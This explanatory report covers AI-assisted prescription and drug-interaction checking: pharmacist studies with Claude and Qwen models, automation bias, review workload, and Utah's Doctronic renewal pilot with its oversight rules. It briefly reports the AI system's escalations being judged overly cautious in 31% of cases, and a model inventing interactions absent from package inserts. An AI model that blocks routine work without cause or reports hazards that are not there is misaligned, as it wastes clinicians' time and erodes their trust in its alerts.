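The procedure relies on pharmacists to catch the software's errors, and the evidence that they do so is recent. Ong and colleagues' scoping review of research up to October 2024 found 30 studies of generative AI and medication harm, none of which had tested a model prospectively in its intended setting.

In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave six pharmacists from two hospitals 40 complex, invented cases containing 91 prescribing errors, including drug interactions. The pharmacists reviewed some cases alone and others with notes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

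Pharmacists' accuracy was 61% with the model and 46% without it, but the differences between pharmacist, model and the two together were not statistically significant (p = 0.38). Pharmacist and model together caught 66% of the errors that could cause serious harm, compared with 52% for the model alone. On dosing errors, pharmacists' accuracy fell from 52% without the model to 43% with it. Ong and colleagues compare this drop with research in which inaccurate AI predictions made radiologists perform worse.

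Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*. Two junior pharmacists at a Shanghai hospital reviewed 213 real prescriptions, with each prescription reviewed once with help from Qwen3-14B and once without. The model received the package insert for each drug. Senior pharmacists had judged 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate.

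| | Pharmacist alone | Pharmacist with model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.6% | 97.2% |
| Inappropriate prescriptions caught | 55% | 98% |
| Appropriate prescriptions passed | 94.0% | 96.7% |
| Mean time per prescription | 2.33 minutes | 1.12 minutes |

None of the 213 prescriptions contained a clinically significant interaction, so the study can't show whether the model helps pharmacists find one. But without the inserts, Qwen3-14B produced 42 hallucinations, including 16 interactions that the inserts don't mention. With the inserts, it produced ten, eight of them about interactions.

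The pharmacists filtered the model's alerts fairly well. They overrode 11 of 77; ten of those overrides were right, and the other dismissed a real problem. They also accepted five of the model's 15 false alarms, although the senior panel later decided that three of those five prescriptions were inappropriate after all.

This result is encouraging, but the experiment couldn't test what the pharmacists would do when the model missed something. The model flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions, and every problem the pharmacists reported was one it had flagged.

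*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (2024), by Pais, Liu and colleagues, describes an earlier system with a narrower job at Amazon's online pharmacy. A language model extracts the dose, frequency and other parts of a prescription's directions, then pharmacy rules and safety guardrails assemble these into instructions for the patient. In a test in the live pharmacy, near misses (errors that staff caught before they reached a patient) fell by 33%. The system didn't check drug interactions, but it divided the work much like a checker that uses a model for extraction and fixed code for the rest.

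### Automation bias and the "checked" mark

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's cues instead of checking for oneself. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested what happens when the cues are wrong. They asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe for nine invented patients, each with one drug that was clearly unsafe. For some patients, the software gave a correct alert. For others, it missed the unsafe drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one. For the rest, it gave no alerts, and the students knew this.

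| | No decision support | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who missed the unsafe drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Students who left out the safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |
| All prescribing errors | 320 | 132 | 597 |

Wrong alerts raised the total number of errors by 86.6%, although the students had access to a drug reference and had been told that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check. In a follow-up simulation, summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Reduced verification of medication alerts increases prescribing errors*, students consulted references less often when decision support was present, even when it was incorrect.

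Experienced pharmacists would probably do better than students. The design may also exaggerate the effect of a missing alert, because a student who saw the false alarm could have believed that the problem was already found. Still, the figures allow a rough estimate of how good a check has to be. If r is its recall, the share of unsafe drugs that people miss is:

8.3% × r + 77.8% × (1 − r)

At a recall of 90%, people would miss about 15% of the unsafe drugs, compared with the 49% they missed unaided. The break-even recall is 41%, and the verifier in the cardiology study had an estimated recall of 39%, so showing its verdicts to readers like these students might not have helped. The formula assumes that readers' trust doesn't depend on the check's quality. This is optimistic, because Lyell and colleagues cite evidence that people become worse at noticing failures as automation becomes more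 reliable.

A "checked" mark carries the same risk, because it implies that someone or something else has already checked the answer. It should appear only when the check ran on a complete list and left no claim unresolved, and it should link directly to the database entries. A general disclaimer is unlikely to help much, since telling the students to double-check helped them so little. Lyell and colleagues report that training and prompts to verify have also had little success.

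A better safeguard is to hide the checker's verdict from reviewers in a small share of cases until they have recorded their own. This takes extra time, but it shows whether reviewers are still reading the answers or just agreeing with the checker. Those cases should include answers that the checker passed.

### How many hours the reviews take

In the earlier example, a checker raised 755 flags on 10,000 claims. Reading them at three minutes each would take about 38 hours, most of it spent on flags that matter little.

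No one has published the mix of severities among a checker's flags. UpToDate's grades for ChatGPT-5's alerts in the intensive care study can stand in for it. Applied to the 755 flags, the same proportions give:

| Flags that a pharmacist reads | Number | Time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| All | 755 | 38 hours |
| "Monitor" and above | 356 | 18 hours |
| "Change treatment" and above | 83 | 4.2 hours |
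| "Avoid" only | 22 | 1.1 hours |

Three minutes is roughly enough time to read a flag but not to resolve one. Liu and colleagues' pharmacists needed 2.33 minutes unaided for prescriptions with a median of two drugs, with no phone calls to make. Ong and colleagues allowed about 12 minutes for each complex hospital case. The clarithromycin case took 20 minutes from start to finish.

If 30 of the 83 more serious flags are correct and take 20 minutes each, while the other 53 take three minutes each, the total is almost 13 hours, three times the simple estimate. Reviewing all 755 flags on the same assumptions would take about 114 hours, so a hospital that budgets only for reading time will not have enough pharmacist hours to review them.

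Filtering by severity leaves 672 flags that nobody reads. Reviewing a random 5% of these, 34 flags, would take under two hours and could show whether the filter is excluding anything serious. If the 10,000 claims represent a week's use, a hospital can expect about three "avoid" flags a day. These are urgent and can come at any hour, so having a reviewer available at night is harder than finding enough hours for the work.

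### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah has tried a published escalation procedure on real patients. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The system can't prescribe a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. Its list of about 190 drugs includes simvastatin, diltiazem, naproxen and the anticoagulant apixaban, so drugs on the list can easily interact.

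The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 for 12 months with one possible extension, contains the escalation rules. A case goes to a licensed physician when:

- the patient asks for one, at any point
- a pharmacist has a concern about a renewal, which must arrive marked as AI-generated
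- pharmacy records show a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule
- the system detects conflicting information, too much clinical complexity or a possible complication of the drug

Medical Economics (2026) adds that the system must escalate any potential drug interaction it detects, and Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic checks prescriptions for interactions against a database. The agreement promises "immediate" attention for urgent cases but sets no limit in minutes and no severity threshold for interactions. Patients whose identity or prescription the system can't verify get an email address for technical support, which is little help to someone who has run out of blood-pressure tablets.

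Human review shrinks in stages. A physician approves every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. After that, they review a sample of 5 to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the second stage as a 10% sample, which would be more likely to miss harmful renewals. If one renewal in 100 were harmful, reviewing 100 renewals would find no harmful ones 37% of the time, while reviewing 1,000 would almost certainly find some.

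Fierce Healthcare also reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. With these second reviews included, at least one physician supported renewal 97% of the time. That figure makes the system look better because a second opinion sought only in doubtful cases can raise the rate of agreement but not lower it. Physicians considered 69% of the cases the system escalated on clinical grounds appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

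Doctronic's own physicians made these judgments, and the results cover renewals as a whole rather than drug interactions specifically. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, though outside testers had found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after it was made, and in April called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every refill. This fairly defends only the first stage of the pilot. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides, the state has since arranged outside validation of the data, tightened the requirements on health records and removed one drug from the pilot's list. The stricter record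 requirements may matter most for interactions, since finding them depends on a complete list of the patient's drugs.

### What regulators expect of the reviewer

*Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah. For most interaction checkers, the more ordinary question is whether they count as medical devices.

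The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. Among other conditions, the software must serve health professionals and let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in guidance revised in January 2026. Showing a flagged answer beside the dated database entry fits the conditions better than showing only "safe" or "unsafe". Software that advises patients directly falls outside this exemption, though the FDA doesn't actively regulate all of it.

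The EU AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess. The duties were due to start for those devices in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028.

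Both sets of rules assume that a person who can check the advice will do so. Lyell and colleagues' students had everything they needed to check the alerts and mostly followed them anyway. Even if a hospital formally meets the rules, its reviewers may approve whatever the software suggests unless the hospital gives them enough time and measures how often they disagree with it.

### Learning from reviews and overrides

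Every closed case should leave a reason as well as a decision, because the reason determines who has to fix something.

| What the review finds | Who acts | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| The checker misread the sentence | Developer | The extraction rule, and a new routine test case |
| The database entry is wrong or outdated | Medication-safety pharmacist | A report to the publisher, and a dated local correction until it replies |
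| The flag is right, but clinicians already manage the risk | The committee that oversees alerts | A rule for such patients, or a milder alert |
| Someone acted on wrong advice | The hospital's incident team | An incident report, and notice to the model's supplier |
| The checker passed a dangerous answer | Developer and medication-safety pharmacist | A new test case, and a search of past answers for the same pair |

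A local correction needs a second pharmacist's approval and an expiry date, because a hurried decision to suppress one entry could otherwise outlast the reason for it. Wrong answers that the software withheld before anyone read them don't each need an incident report, but a monthly count of them would show whether a new version of the model is worse.

Someone should also review the overrides. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* notes recommendations that clinicians give a reason for each override, that hospitals audit these regularly, and that a second person independently check high-risk decisions. A second pharmacist could review every override of an "avoid" flag. Even if clinicians overrode all 22 in the example, reading them would take about an hour. For milder flags, a sample is enough.

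Feedback can easily lead to badly set thresholds, because unnecessary alerts produce complaints and missed errors usually don't. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after finding that some escalations were overly cautious. That may be reasonable, but the physicians' verdicts on those escalations can't show how many harmful renewals a looser setting would let through. Before relaxing an alert, a hospital should repeat the silent trial with the new setting, this time with pharmacists reviewing the cases it would no longer flag.

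The number of cases also matters. If pharmacists review 100 such cases and find no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3%. That may be acceptable for a pair that only needs monitoring, but it is not for simvastatin with clarithromycin. The alert for that pair should stay as it is, however often doctors dismiss it, unless the pair's grade changes in the database.
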